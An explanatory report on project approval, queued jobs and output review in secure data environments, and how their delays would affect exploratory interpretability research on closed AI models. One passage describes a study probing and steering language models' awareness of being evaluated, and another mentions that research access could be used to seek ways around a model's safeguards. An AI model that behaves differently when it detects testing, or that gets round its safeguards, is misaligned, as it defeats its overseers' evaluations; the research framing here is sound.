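# Exploratory interpretability research under project approval, queued jobs and output review

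## The approval-and-review cycle and what exploratory interpretability involves

A secure environment is a controlled computer system in which outsiders analyse material that they may not take away. Statistical offices and health services run such systems so that researchers can study survey answers, tax records or patient files. In the UK they are usually called "trusted research environments". The custodian of the material must first approve a project, the researcher then runs code inside the environment, and staff check the results before any of them leave. This approval-and-review cycle is well established in Britain, and the European Union is building its health data system on the same plan. According to a flyer from SPMS (2025), the shared-services body of Portugal's health ministry, researchers will apply through harmonised forms from 2029 and, if approved, process the data in a secure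 environment.

The arrangement could also be used for artificial intelligence. Developers of closed AI models let outsiders send questions and read the answers, but not inspect the internals. A secure environment could give researchers access to those internals, known as white-box access, without giving them a copy of the model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, depends on such access. Much of this research is exploratory, meaning that researchers choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one. How well the approval-and-review cycle suits this work depends on where in the cycle researchers have to wait.

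### What each step guards against

Many custodians organize their controls around the *Five Safes* framework, which consists of five questions: whether the use of the data is appropriate and lawful, whether the users are trustworthy, whether the data carry a disclosure risk, whether the facility limits misuse and mistakes, and whether the results are safe to publish. The steps of the cycle follow from these questions.

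A project starts with an application that states its purpose. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks applicants to its Secure Research Service for their aims, methods and data needs. Reviewers check feasibility and ethics, the data owners give or refuse consent, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. This process guards against uses that the public or the data owners never agreed to. Researchers who pass it receive a purpose-bound approval, which lets them use the material only for the questions in their application.

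Going further requires an amendment, a formal request to change the project. ADR UK's *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS* lists scope, additional data, extensions and people among the changes that ONS users can request. At UK LLC, a service that gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, researchers must also submit an amendment if they feel their research question shifting. UK LLC's *Requesting an amendment* explains that if the new question would need a new lay summary, the team must submit a new application.

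Custodians also vet researchers, to guard against carelessness as much as dishonesty. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study of 22 secure environments, found that 17 of the 20 operators who answered the question required training. Many also had researchers sign an agreement, and those who broke it could, in extreme cases, lose their jobs.

Staff then prepare the data by replacing patient numbers with project-specific codes, shortening dates of birth to a month or a year, and supplying only what the project needs. This is meant to stop researchers from recognising a person, by accident or on purpose, and to make it impractical to link data from different projects. Preparation can fail. One operator told the interviewers that a field for hospital names held private addresses in some records, and that researchers saw them before staff withdrew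 the data.

In most environments, the code runs on a remote desktop with no internet access and no way to copy text out via the clipboard. These barriers guard against theft and accidental disclosure, but the researcher can still view tables and charts on the screen. On OpenSAFELY, an English platform for patient records, the researcher instead writes a script using dummy data and submits it as a queued job, which runs without live interaction when the system reaches it.

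Output review also guards against results that look harmless but reveal something about a person. A table about 26 patients and a later one about 27 may each be safe, but anyone who compares them learns something about the added patient. Most of the operators interviewed therefore set a minimum number of people behind any figure, usually five to ten, and staff check each file that a researcher asks to export. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend that two people check each output, looking only for confidentiality risks. They doubt that a checker can usefully enforce a project's scope. They had evidence of only two outputs that fell outside it, both in obviously different subject areas, and they think researchers are most likely to go outside the scope where changing it is slow and cumbersome.

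After release the researcher can publish the result or show it to colleagues outside the project. Some services clear results twice, once for drafts and once for publication. Green and colleagues advise against this, and ONS moved to a single level of clearance in June 2024. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) presents the change as a way to shorten the wait.

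The same steps could be applied in the same order to a closed AI model, but their purpose would be to protect the model rather than individual records. The rule requiring a minimum number of people per table cell has no obvious equivalent for a file of numbers taken from inside a model. Nine of the 22 operators said that algorithms, software and scripts were very challenging to check because a user could hide individual records in them. ONS does not allow its users to import or export machine-learning model files at all. Experience with official data is therefore better evidence of how long the steps take than of what a reviewer of AI research could safely approve for release.

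### A small interpretability project

Current AI models turn an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Researchers can record these activations and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from them. They can also steer the model, which means changing its activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes.

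One small example comes from the board game Othello, in which black and white take turns and one move can flip the colour of pieces far across the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves from the list of previous moves, without giving it the board. They then fitted probes to its activations to find out whether these encoded the state of the board. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had an error rate of 20.4% when classifying squares as black, white or empty. A more elaborate probe reduced this to 1.7%. The model seemed to represent the board in a form that could not be recovered by any weighted sum.

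In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Neel Nanda described working on the puzzle for about 20 hours without a clear plan. He plotted how much each layer contributed to the predicted moves, and looked at several other plots that didn't help. Then he ran the model on two games that differed only in the last move and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying just one neuron's activation, a single number in the fifth layer, recovered 75% of the difference he was tracking.

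Nanda looked up the positions in which this neuron was most active and was surprised to find that square D1 was white and E2 black in some, and the reverse in others. The pattern only made sense relative to whose turn it was, so he stopped asking whether a piece was black or white and asked whether it belonged to the player about to move. He trained a new linear probe on every other move, so that the same colour was always to play, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. To test whether the model used this information, he reversed the activations along the probe's direction for one square, in effect flipping one piece, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. He considered this test the weakest part of the work because it needed some tuning and he had tried it only on individual cases. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the case again in a full paper, *Emergent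 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

The new probe was the third experiment, after the black-and-white probe and the copied neuron. An application would have had to name what the probe was meant to detect. Li's team had probed for black and white, and Nanda thought of "mine or theirs" only because one neuron behaved oddly. He later wrote that he could not recall exactly how the idea had come to him, so he could hardly have named it in an application a few months earlier.

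A loosely worded application, such as "to study how the model represents the board", would have covered the new probe. Vague wording can spare the researcher an amendment, but the custodian then knows less about what it has approved. It would not have shortened the wait for the second result, and the researcher had no third experiment to run until that result arrived.

Othello is a toy, but work on large language models often goes the same way. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether activations differ between test questions and ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts, x⁺ (a real user is talking) and x⁻ (an evaluator is talking), and averaged the difference in activations h at a given layer:

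v = average of [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

The probe's score for a prompt x is the dot product h(x)·v, where v is scaled to length one. Steering replaces h with h + αcv, where c is the typical size of the activations and α sets the strength and the sign.

In all six models, the probe's score separated tests from ordinary conversations reasonably well at the best layer. But the score barely matched what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of a test, and the rank correlation between the score and a rating of the text stayed below 0.19. Heidari and colleagues give this mismatch as their reason for then steering four of the models. They found that pushing activations towards the "test" side could make the text mention testing more often.

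A probe alone is less conclusive than it seems. *Line of Sight* (2025) warns that probes often find features that play no causal role in the model, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best reads a concept is not the one that best steers it. Follow-up steering experiments can fail too. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer left the model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers probed other layers to find out why and saw the effect fade within a few layers. They then steered a range of layers together, which worked. An applicant can list probing and steering as methods, but the choice of layer and direction, and whether the method needs fixing, depend on the results.

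### Elapsed time

Call one pass of choosing an experiment, running it, seeing the result and deciding what to do next a round. The time from application to last release is then roughly

T = A + m·a + n·(w + q) + k·r

A is the time for initial approval, and each of the m amendments takes time a. Each of the n rounds takes time w for work and time q for queueing and running. Each of the k output reviews takes time r. The sum is correct only if nothing overlaps, so it overstates the total for a researcher who keeps working during a review.

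The value of k depends on when researchers may see their own results. If they see them only after output review, every round needs a review and k equals n. With inside viewing, researchers see results within the secure environment before review, so k is only the number of releases.

To illustrate the gap, suppose a project has no approval time and no amendments. It has 30 rounds that take 0.1 working day each, and reviews take 5 working days.

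| Arrangement | Rounds | Reviews | Total, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results seen only after review (k = 30) | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 30 × 5 = 150 | 153 |
| Inside viewing, two releases (k = 2) | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 13 |

The researcher can finish exploring after three days of work if inside viewing is available, and the remaining ten days delay only publication. Otherwise, the researcher has to wait five days between each result and the next experiment.

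The five-day figure is hypothetical but not excessive. SRS's *Service updates*, an undated bulletin for users of the ONS service, told them to allow at least 10 working days for an output request and put the recent average closer to 15. At 15 days, the two totals become 453 and 33 days. Green and colleagues describe a much faster hypothetical service that averages 1.3 days, but the totals would still be 42 and just under 6 days. Two releases is also plausible. In the interview study, some projects exported results daily and others only at the end, and one environment allowed student projects exactly two releases.

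In his diary, Nanda describes at least ten rounds, several of them dead ends, in a project that took him two and a half days. A five-day review for each round would have added at least 50 working days.

Researchers can go through fewer reviews by submitting many experiments at once. Heidari and colleagues tried a grid of layers and steering strengths, which a single review could cover. Batching works as long as the researcher can list the experiments beforehand, and Nanda could not do that with his third experiment.

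Approval can also take a long time. In the year to September 2026, the median ONS application took 50 working days from submission to approval, including the time applicants spent answering queries, and the data then took a median of 17 more to reach the researcher. That wait comes once, before the first round, but a project may need an amendment in the middle of the work. ONS reviews change requests in the same way as applications, and if one took 50 working days, it would take as long as ten of the invented reviews.

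Inside viewing looks like the remedy that gives up the least protection, because reviewers still check results before they leave the environment. But researchers see unreviewed material, so protection depends more on vetting and on the barriers around the environment. For each real system, the custodian has to work out which terms of the formula are large and which it can reduce without losing the protection.

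## United States research data centres: the time before work can start

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms where outside researchers analyse confidential records from US government agencies. Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau runs them with these host institutions but keeps the records on its own servers. Researchers work at terminals under security cameras, without phones or internet access. They see their results on screen immediately while working there, but first-time users can expect to wait about half a year between submitting an application and opening their first file.

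Sixteen statistical agencies and units take applications through one website, the Standard Application Process (SAP) portal, which they built after a 2018 law called for a common procedure. According to the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026), six of the sixteen offer data through the centres, including the Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The others provide access through their own networks, offices or laptops.

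### What an applicant must show

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, last revised in June 2026, lists seven criteria, most of which any data custodian might set. The project must be lawful, feasible and compatible with public trust. It must also have a statistical purpose, protect the people and firms in the records, and need more than public data can provide.

The seventh criterion is that the project must benefit the Census Bureau. This requirement comes from Title 13, the US law that protects census data. Applicants choose from thirteen kinds of benefit, such as improving the quality of a dataset or the list from which a survey draws its sample, and explain how the project will provide what they chose.

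A research proposal takes several drafts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2024) tell researchers to start with the administrator of their local centre, who will probably want an overview of two or three pages. The full application specifies the datasets and years needed, how to link the datasets, and the equations to estimate, including their variables. It also includes a timeline that ties each task to a benefit. Projects typically last three to five years.

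The guidelines include a sample timeline for a study of trade flows. In its fourth year, the hypothetical team extends an earlier model using feedback from the peer review of its first paper. An application can therefore allow for learning during the project. But this team already knew which model it would extend and what it would add, and Nanda could not have planned his Othello probe that way.

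### From proposal to first analysis

Review times depend on how many agencies must approve an application. *How long does it take to review an application?*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, explains the limits set by a government policy in December 2022. A single agency has 12 weeks, and when several must approve, they have 24. For example, both the Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service must approve use of the Longitudinal Business Database. There is no limit if a body outside the Standard Application Process (SAP) is involved in the decision, as South Carolina is for its records of food and welfare payments.

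These are upper limits, and agencies usually finish sooner. But the limits exclude the time applicants spend making changes that reviewers have asked for, so a month of revisions adds a month to the wait. Agencies can also request extensions.

After approval, each researcher who will see Census Bureau data must obtain Special Sworn Status. This involves fingerprints, an online background check, an interview and, finally, a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Applicants must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. The Bureau advises them to allow at least three to four months. This adds to the wait for project approval, because the Bureau accepts the paperwork only after approval has established that the person needs the status. Researchers whose status is still active from an earlier project can skip this step.

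If researchers want to link their own data about people to government records, the Census Bureau must first process the files, which costs at least $25,000 per dataset. The bureau typically needs about six weeks after receiving the files to make them selectable for the project. This step doesn't depend on the background check, so the two can probably overlap.

The National Center for Health Statistics usually takes 8 to 12 weeks to review an application, according to its *Application Review and Committee Decision*. Researchers then complete confidentiality paperwork, pay an invoice and wait for staff to build the dataset before they can book a visit.

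| Step | Official time | When it starts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting with an administrator | No figure | Before submission | U.S. Census Bureau, July 2024 |
| Review by one agency | Up to 12 weeks | After submission | NCSES, under the 2022 policy |
| Review by several agencies | Up to 24 weeks | After submission, instead of the 12 weeks | NCSES, under the 2022 policy |
| Special Sworn Status | At least 3 to 4 months | After approval | U.S. Census Bureau, June 2026 |
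| Processing files that the researcher supplies | About 6 weeks | Once the files arrive | U.S. Census Bureau, June 2026 |
| Output review | About 6 weeks | Once the output exists | U.S. Census Bureau, June 2026 |

For a newcomer who needs only Census Bureau data, 12 weeks of review and three to four months of vetting add up to roughly 25 to 29 weeks. If a second agency is involved, the total is 37 to 41 weeks. Both ranges add a maximum for one step to a minimum for the other, so they are not measured averages. The median ONS waits, which total about 13 weeks, are based on applicants' actual waiting times.

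The output review at the end is slow too. The six weeks include a first check by the centre's administrator, any revisions, and a review by a disclosure officer. Simple requests take less time, and riskier ones must go to a board. Researchers can get a quicker answer if they ask to release only the sign of each estimate and whether it is statistically significant.

In a research data centre, A would be 125 to 145 working days for the hypothetical project from the previous section, which has 30 rounds and two releases. The two reviews would take 60 working days in total and the exploring three, so the whole project would take 188 to 208. If each result had to clear review before the researcher could see it, the reviews alone would take 900 working days. Exploration is possible in these centres, despite some of the longest waits in the cycle, because researchers can view results inside the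 centre before review.

Researchers can view results inside the centre before review, but they may not discuss even a sample size or a preliminary finding outside it until reviewers have cleared it. The Census Bureau strongly discourages them from releasing intermediate numbers to show a supervisor or co-author, because each release can limit what they may release later. Team members with sworn status can look at the same results from any centre and exchange messages within the system. If the next step depends on advice from someone without that status, the team has to wait for a review or have that person vetted.

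### Changes and suspensions

NCHS expedites its review of minor amendments, such as a new team member, a missing variable or a different output. A new research question needs a new application, which takes another 8 to 12 weeks. NCHS releases only output that the approved application describes, so a researcher who finds something unexpected can study it in the centre but may need an amendment to take the results out.

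Once the Census Bureau has approved a dataset for a project, it adds new years of that dataset automatically. It requires a new justification for outside data that the proposal did not list. A new assistant who will handle the data needs sworn status, so a team that discovers in its second year that it lacks a skill may wait months for help.

There is little evidence on how long amendments take in practice. RTI International, a research contractor, used the SAP for a project on foreign-born scientists in the US workforce. In its reports, collected in America's DataHub Consortium's *Foreign Born Scientists and Engineers in the Workforce*, RTI wrote that the SAP streamlined requests. But three times in a row, it also mentioned delays when the team modified its application. It gave no durations and did not say whether the agencies had already approved the application. The reports support the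 view that changes add time, but they don't provide a value for a, the length of an amendment.

Agencies can also stop taking applications. The June 2026 edition of the SAP guide opens with two such notices. The National Center for Education Statistics was accepting no new applications and had paused its review of those it already had. The pause may have begun much earlier. A year before, Public Citizen's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), in a lawsuit by an association of scholars and practitioners, alleged that the government had stopped processing applications for restricted education data. The center's notice was still on the SAP Portal's *About the Agency* page in late August 2026.

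The other notice, *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*, came from the IRS's Statistics of Income division, which had postponed the 2025 round of its own research programme. The division said that it would reconsider once it had enough staff, and that requests for tax data through the research data centres could continue. The suspension has ended, and the IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* set September 2026 for new applications. Neither notice closed the research data centres, but both show that a 12-week limit gives an applicant little assurance if the agency can stop reviewing.

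### How nearby centres changed economists' research

Waiting times alone don't measure how much research is lost. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) provides the best evidence on access. It studies what happened to economists when a centre opened at their university. The Census Bureau opened 31 centres between 1994 and 2019, in a partly random order. Some openings followed a change of university leadership or one professor's campaign, and funders wanted to spread the centres around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

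The study follows 10,060 economists who do mainly empirical work, from 1990 to 2019. About 79% of them never had a centre at their own institution. In simplified form, the main equation is

y = α + β·Post + μ + δ + ε

Here y counts one economist's papers of a given kind in one year, and α is a constant. Post is 0 until the economist's own university has a centre and 1 from then on. μ accounts for lasting differences between individuals, δ accounts for whatever happened that year at universities of similar rank, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of a local centre, measured by comparing the change among economists who gained a centre with the change over the same years among empirical economists who had none.

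A local centre raised the number of papers using the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the average. The average was very low, so the increase was about one extra paper a year for every 170 economists. Publications in leading journals rose by about 18%, or 0.023 papers per economist per year. This is almost four times the increase in papers that used the data, so most of the gain must have come from other work. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the confidential data, the effects shrank by only 21% to 25%.

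They think a centre makes people aware of research based on such data, which changes what those people work on. After an opening, economists were 9.3% more likely to write on topics common in research from the centres, with no significant rise for other topics. The economists also made more use of methods that look for natural experiments. Productivity rose only among economists who cited work from the centres or had colleagues using them. That result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because a new centre itself leads people to cite such work.

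Several checks support the main result. Publication rates were flat before the centres opened, and theoretical economists, who had no use for the data, saw no gain. Economists at nearby universities without a centre also benefited, which makes it less likely that the gains simply reflected host universities investing in economics at the same time.

Distance seems to have deterred many researchers. Use of the data fell by more than half at 50 miles from a centre, and beyond five miles the users were mainly economists with outside funding, who could pay an assistant to do the work on site. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) quotes an administrator who thought an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. Established authors were also overrepresented. Of the papers using the data, 59% had an author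 who had already published in one of the top five journals, compared with 38% of other papers.

So the difficulty of getting access influences who does research and what they study. This design cannot measure the effect of delay, however. A new centre spared local economists a journey, but they still had to write the same application, pass the same background check and wait for the same output review as economists without a local centre. Because delay hardly differed between the two groups, comparing them cannot show what a shorter wait would have done. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not address whether the current rules help or stifle research.

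Publication records also do not show which projects economists abandoned or never proposed, or how many analyses they ran before settling on one. The study covers only one discipline, and its authors caution that the findings may not apply to places without such physical barriers to access.

Interviews suggest that the procedure itself is also a burden. Sarathy and boyd interviewed 15 people for *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, including Census Bureau staff, centre administrators and researchers, and describe access as "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable". They attribute this to agencies' fears that users might identify people in the data or undermine trust in official statistics. The interviews help explain why the procedure is slow, but they don't measure the effects of the delay.

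### Which of these waits would apply to AI models

Much of the wait in the United States has causes that would not apply to a closed AI model. Title 13 requires applicants to show a benefit to the Census Bureau and take an oath. Tax records come under a separate law, and the time limit doubles when a second agency is involved. A model usually has one owner, who can decide without consulting another custodian. If the researcher studies the model using invented or public prompts, there may be no personal records to protect. The 24-week limit is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer would need.

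Vetting is more likely to carry over to interpretability research. A developer would worry about theft of the model, so it would want to know who was working near the weights, the numbers that define the model. It could still shorten the wait by vetting people while it reviews their project. On the Census Bureau's figures, doing both at once would cut the total from 25–29 weeks to 13–17, though the developer would waste some checks on people whose projects it then turned down.

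One drawback of having a single owner is that it can close off access without anyone else's agreement. The education statistics agency did this when it stopped reviewing applications, and a developer could withdraw access just as easily. Researchers who expect long or uncertain waits may not apply at all. Some of Nagaraj and Tranchero's interviewees pointed out that administrative data from other countries are often as good and easier to get. Similarly, interpretability researchers can download open-weight models and start the same day. If many did so because approval was slow, closed models would receive less scrutiny, even though interpretability research as a whole carried on.

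## Two English heart studies: the time needed to change a question

The American sources gave no figure for a, the length of an amendment. In *The Road to Hell Winds on*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) published figures from two studies of congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth). Both studies, LAUNCHES and CHAMPION, used linked data, which researchers create by matching the records that different organisations hold on the same patient.

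### What the studies asked, and who had to agree

England's national heart audit reports how many children at each hospital survive the first month after surgery. About 98% do, so the figure no longer separates good services from weaker ones. The Health Research Authority's *LAUNCHES QI*, a public summary of the first study, lists five datasets to link: the heart audit, two intensive care audits, hospital records and death records. The team wanted to follow patients through their care, find better measures of quality and see how services varied. The Health Research Authority's *CHAMPION*, which covers the second study, describes a plan to use the same combined data to compare hospitals on adult heart surgery and study survival over years.

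The heart records went back to 2000, and the team could not contact every patient for consent. *The road to hell is paved with good intentions* (Taylor, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) explains that several bodies therefore had to review the study. A research ethics committee had to approve it, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers requests to use patient information without consent, had to support it. Three organisations controlled the five datasets, and each made its own decision. UCL checked data protection and insurance before these reviews began.

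The team had allowed six months for the process, but the final dataset arrived 2.5 years after LAUNCHES started in March 2018. University, ethics and confidentiality permissions took eight months, the data applications took three to seven months, and the data took another seven to ten months to arrive.

The team expected CHAMPION to be simpler because UCL already held most of the data. Permission to re-use those data took 1 year and 10 months. This delay came from changing the question, since the records were on UCL's computers the whole time. The remaining datasets took another 18 months, and most of that delay came from adding new data.

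### What each change cost

Adding a researcher or moving the end date counted as a minor amendment. In LAUNCHES, each approval for such a change took one to four months, and most changes needed several. When data came late, the team had to extend the study, which required an amendment.

A small change to the data could also require several amendments. In its first LAUNCHES applications, the team wrote that it would request two items from the death records: whether a patient was alive, and the patient's age when last known to be alive or dead. Its advisory group then suggested adding the hospital's name and the type of residence at death. Because the applications had named the items, the addition led to a series of amendments. The team thinks it would have needed none if it had written only that it would use death records. But it needed another amendment partly because it had not specified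 how many decimal places it needed for age.

A change at one body can put the paperwork at the others out of date because the bodies check each other's approvals. For example, the UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* require applicants to show that any outside approval matches their application, including amendments.

CHAMPION's first substantial amendment added an objective, extended the heart audit and death records from 2017 to 2022, and linked a national register of congenital anomalies. Approval took ten months, and the audit and death records took another seven months to arrive. The register data arrived two years later, with one month of funding left, so the team had to extend the study again to analyse them.

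Ten months is probably longer than such a change would normally take, because two of the data controllers changed while the amendment was under way and the new ones had no procedure for handling it. The figure is approximate, since Taylor and colleagues say elsewhere that one of these approvals took a year.

The second substantial amendment added an objective that stakeholders considered important and changed which items the team would receive from the register. The team was among the register's first users. It had consulted the data controllers but still asked for items that did not suit its purpose. This is the closest either study came to the situation of an interpretability researcher, who often learns what to ask for only by working with the material.

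The changes produced research. The heart audit records procedures, so it misses children who never had one. *Congenital heart disease in England* (Huang, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the register to follow cases from diagnosis before birth to the end of infancy. *Pulmonary Atresia With Intact Septum Survival, Reintervention, and Days in Hospital* used the heart audit up to March 2022, but its links to hospital and children's intensive care records still stopped at March 2017, so the update had renewed only part of the combined dataset.

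Taylor and colleagues conclude that the system discourages amendments and stifles innovation. Their figures make this plausible, since a team with two years of funding left would think hard before starting a change that might take 17 months. However, they don't list any questions they gave up, and they did make two substantial amendments. They also say that the linked data could answer many questions outside the scope of both studies, and that they expect to have to destroy the data eventually. Overall, they give much better evidence of how long amendments take than of how much research the delays prevented.

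### Why a new question counted as a new project

The Confidentiality Advisory Group's support for using patient records is based on the "precise details originally provided", according to *Maintaining your approvals* from IRAS, the UK's online system for research applications. It does not cover a new purpose until the group agrees to the change. Data controllers also give permission for specific purposes. NHS England's *Contract and agreements* describes a separate data sharing agreement for each approved request, which sets out the data and the purpose. LAUNCHES had permission to study patients' care and the quality of services, which did not cover CHAMPION's new measures for adult surgery.

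One controller, NHS Digital, did treat CHAMPION as an amendment to the LAUNCHES agreement, but this saved little time because its reviewers asked new questions about sections they had already approved. Taylor and colleagues were still waiting for its decision when they published in 2021. Later, NHS Digital staff removed everything about one of the two studies from the joint agreement, and the team noticed before signing.

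Consent is one good reason to tie approval to a purpose. Patients had not agreed to either study, so the case for using their records depended on what each study was for. Patients also need to know about a use before they can opt out of it, and the Health Research Authority's *Guidance for CAG applicants* tells researchers to publish a clear description of the work and offer patients a way to opt out of that project.

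Public trust is another reason. In *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, a patient and public advisory group recommends making it easy for people to choose how researchers use their NHS data. If one approval covered any research, people would have little to choose between.

A stated purpose also helps to prevent misuse. Reviewers can ask whether the project needs each item of data, and auditors can later compare what researchers did with what they promised. NHS Digital's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* describes such audits. These audits matter more when a custodian sends records to a university, because the custodian can no longer see how researchers use them.

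### Whether these reasons require so long a wait

All three reasons support having someone examine a new question before work on it starts, but they do not explain most of the delays that Taylor and colleagues report. The durations in the table below come from their two papers, and the last column is a judgement based on the three reasons.

| Cause of delay | Duration | Do purpose limits require it? |
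|---|---|---|
| Data arrived without requested fields or detail | 4, 5 and 17 months | No |
| Data controllers changed during an amendment | 6 months and 1 year for approvals | Some review, but not the wait for a new procedure |
| No case officer available, in a third study | 6 months | No |
| Adding a team member | Up to 6 weeks per agreement | No, though vetting may take time |

Official deadlines also suggest that review can be faster. During the pandemic, government notices let researchers use patient data for COVID-19 work without the usual approval. Before the notices expired in 2022, the Health Research Authority's guidance, *COPI Notice extension*, told researchers who needed the Confidentiality Advisory Group's support to apply at least eight weeks ahead, which implies that the group could decide on a full application in about two months. If several bodies reviewed a new objective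 simultaneously at that speed, approval would take about two months instead of ten.

In their 2021 paper, Taylor and colleagues argue that the fast handling of COVID-19 research proved there was room to simplify. This is only partly convincing, because some of the speed came from temporarily suspending a safeguard. *A synthetic control evaluation of the use of pulse oximeters* lost its full dataset when the notices expired. Reviewers also moved COVID-19 studies to the front of the queue, which they could not have done for every study, and this delayed others, including CHAMPION.

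### How far the evidence reaches

These accounts come from one team of frustrated applicants, and the data controllers might describe the same events differently. The pandemic also lengthened CHAMPION's approvals, but two of the 2.5 years that LAUNCHES took had passed by March 2020. In the team's third study, which began in 2023, NHS England's data took just under a year to arrive. *Models of housing and support to reduce risks of COVID-19 infection*, a paper on another team's trial with homeless people, reports that linking the trial's data through NHS Digital fell more than two years behind and was never finished. That supports the account of slow access, but it does not measure how long amendments take.

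A more important limitation is that UCL received copies of the data. Each controller had to extract, match and send records, then do so again for every update. When the data are already in a custodian's secure environment, a new question about them requires no delivery. In that case, the seven months that CHAMPION waited for updated records would largely disappear, but the ten months of approval might not. Secure environments can also have conflicting rules. In *Understanding the barriers researchers face in accessing sensitive data*, van Hemert, Symmons and colleagues ran one study across two national environments and found that one allowed things the other did not.

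### What a broader purpose would alter

Some health researchers already work under wider approvals. Williams, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *The challenges of replication*, used NHS England's secure environment through a research programme on COVID-19 and heart disease. An ethics committee and NHS England had approved the whole programme. Its own board, which includes data custodians, researchers and members of the public, checked that each project fell within that approval. In *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on rates of congenital heart disease procedures*, a different team used this route to study the heart audit that LAUNCHES and CHAMPION relied on, linked to hospital and death records.

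Greater Manchester's health database went further in 2022, when its approval widened from COVID-19 research to any health research. Researchers there still have to send their question, data needs and methods to a local group, but they don't need a new national approval for each question. Patients can stay informed under such an arrangement if projects are made public. For example, UK LLC, the population studies service, must publish the purpose of every project that receives linked NHS data under its *NHS England requirements and conditions*. None of these sources gives the time from a new question to a decision, so they don't show how much time broader approval saves.

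For research whose questions change weekly, even a minor amendment is too slow. Nanda's whole Othello project took two and a half days. Waiting a month for approval to test for "mine or theirs" would have taken about eight times as long as the project. A ten-month amendment adds around 210 working days to the total T, which is slightly longer than the hypothetical project in an American research data centre would take.

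An AI developer is the only owner of its model, so it should be able to decide much faster. But if its approval covered only listed questions, a researcher with an unexpected result would still have to stop until someone approved the next question, even if it involved the same model and methods.

A developer could instead approve a model, a group of people and a set of methods, such as probing and steering, while ruling out particular uses. Researchers would then need an amendment to study another model or add a colleague, but not to follow up a surprising result. But someone with permission to study how a model recognises tests might use the same access to look for ways around its safeguards. The developer would therefore have to rely more on vetting researchers and checking records of the code they ran.

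## OpenSAFELY: queued code, early sight of results and reviewed release

A custodian that approves methods instead of questions needs to know what researchers run. On OpenSAFELY, the platform for English patient records, researchers write code that the platform runs as queued jobs, and they never handle the records themselves. They must later publish the code. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute develops the platform, and NHS England decides what its users may publish.

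OpenSAFELY supports exploration with queued jobs by letting researchers view results inside the secure environment, so they can try something else without waiting for a reviewer.

### One analysis, from dummy data to release

To find out how far blood pressure checks fell in 2020, for example, a researcher first writes a script and tests it on dummy data, which are made-up records with the same layout as the real ones. The test shows whether the code runs, but the researcher gets no findings about patients until the first job runs on the real records.

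The researcher then submits the job, and the platform runs it on a secure server. Two companies, TPP and EMIS, manage the GP records that OpenSAFELY uses. If the study uses records from both, the same code runs separately in each company's secure environment.

The job's tables and charts stay on the server. To see them, the researcher logs in to a remote desktop and opens Airlock, a web application for viewing results and requesting their release. The Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* describes researchers viewing their outputs, changing their code and running more jobs before they ask to release anything. If checks fell much less in one region than in the others, the researcher could add a breakdown by age and submit another job immediately.

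When the results are ready, the researcher picks the files to release and explains what each contains, how many patients it covers and how it relates to other tables. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* tells researchers to remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest. Two trained checkers then review each file independently. They can approve it, ask for a change, or reject it if it contains data that may never be released, such as figures for a single GP practice. Once both have approved everything, they release the files to a website where the researcher's collaborators can see them.

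Publication needs a further approval. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* requires researchers to submit a nearly finished paper to NHS England, which checks it mainly against the project's stated purpose and usually replies within one to two weeks. The results and conclusions must already be final when they submit it, so the wait does not delay the research.

Output review can still hold up exploration when a study uses both companies' records. Checkers review and release each company's results before the researcher combines them, so a researcher whose next step depends on the combined figure has to wait, even after seeing both companies' results on screen.

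The other situation arises when a researcher releases a result and then runs the analysis again. Patients move and doctors add entries late, so the second run may give slightly different counts. These small differences can identify a person, so checkers may refuse to release the later table. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* therefore advises researchers to finish their analyses before requesting release. This problem would largely disappear with an AI model and invented prompts, because small changes in the results would not come from patients' records.

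OpenSAFELY also recommends releasing the numbers behind a chart instead of the chart itself, so that the researcher can redraw it outside the secure environment without another review. Interpretability researchers could likewise release a single table of probe scores covering every layer and draw their plots from it.

But OpenSAFELY's limits of 5,000 rows per table and 16 MB per file would be too low for activations. Suppose each layer of a model produces 4,096 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). One layer's activations for about 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text, would fill a 16 MB file.

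### Who may see unreleased results

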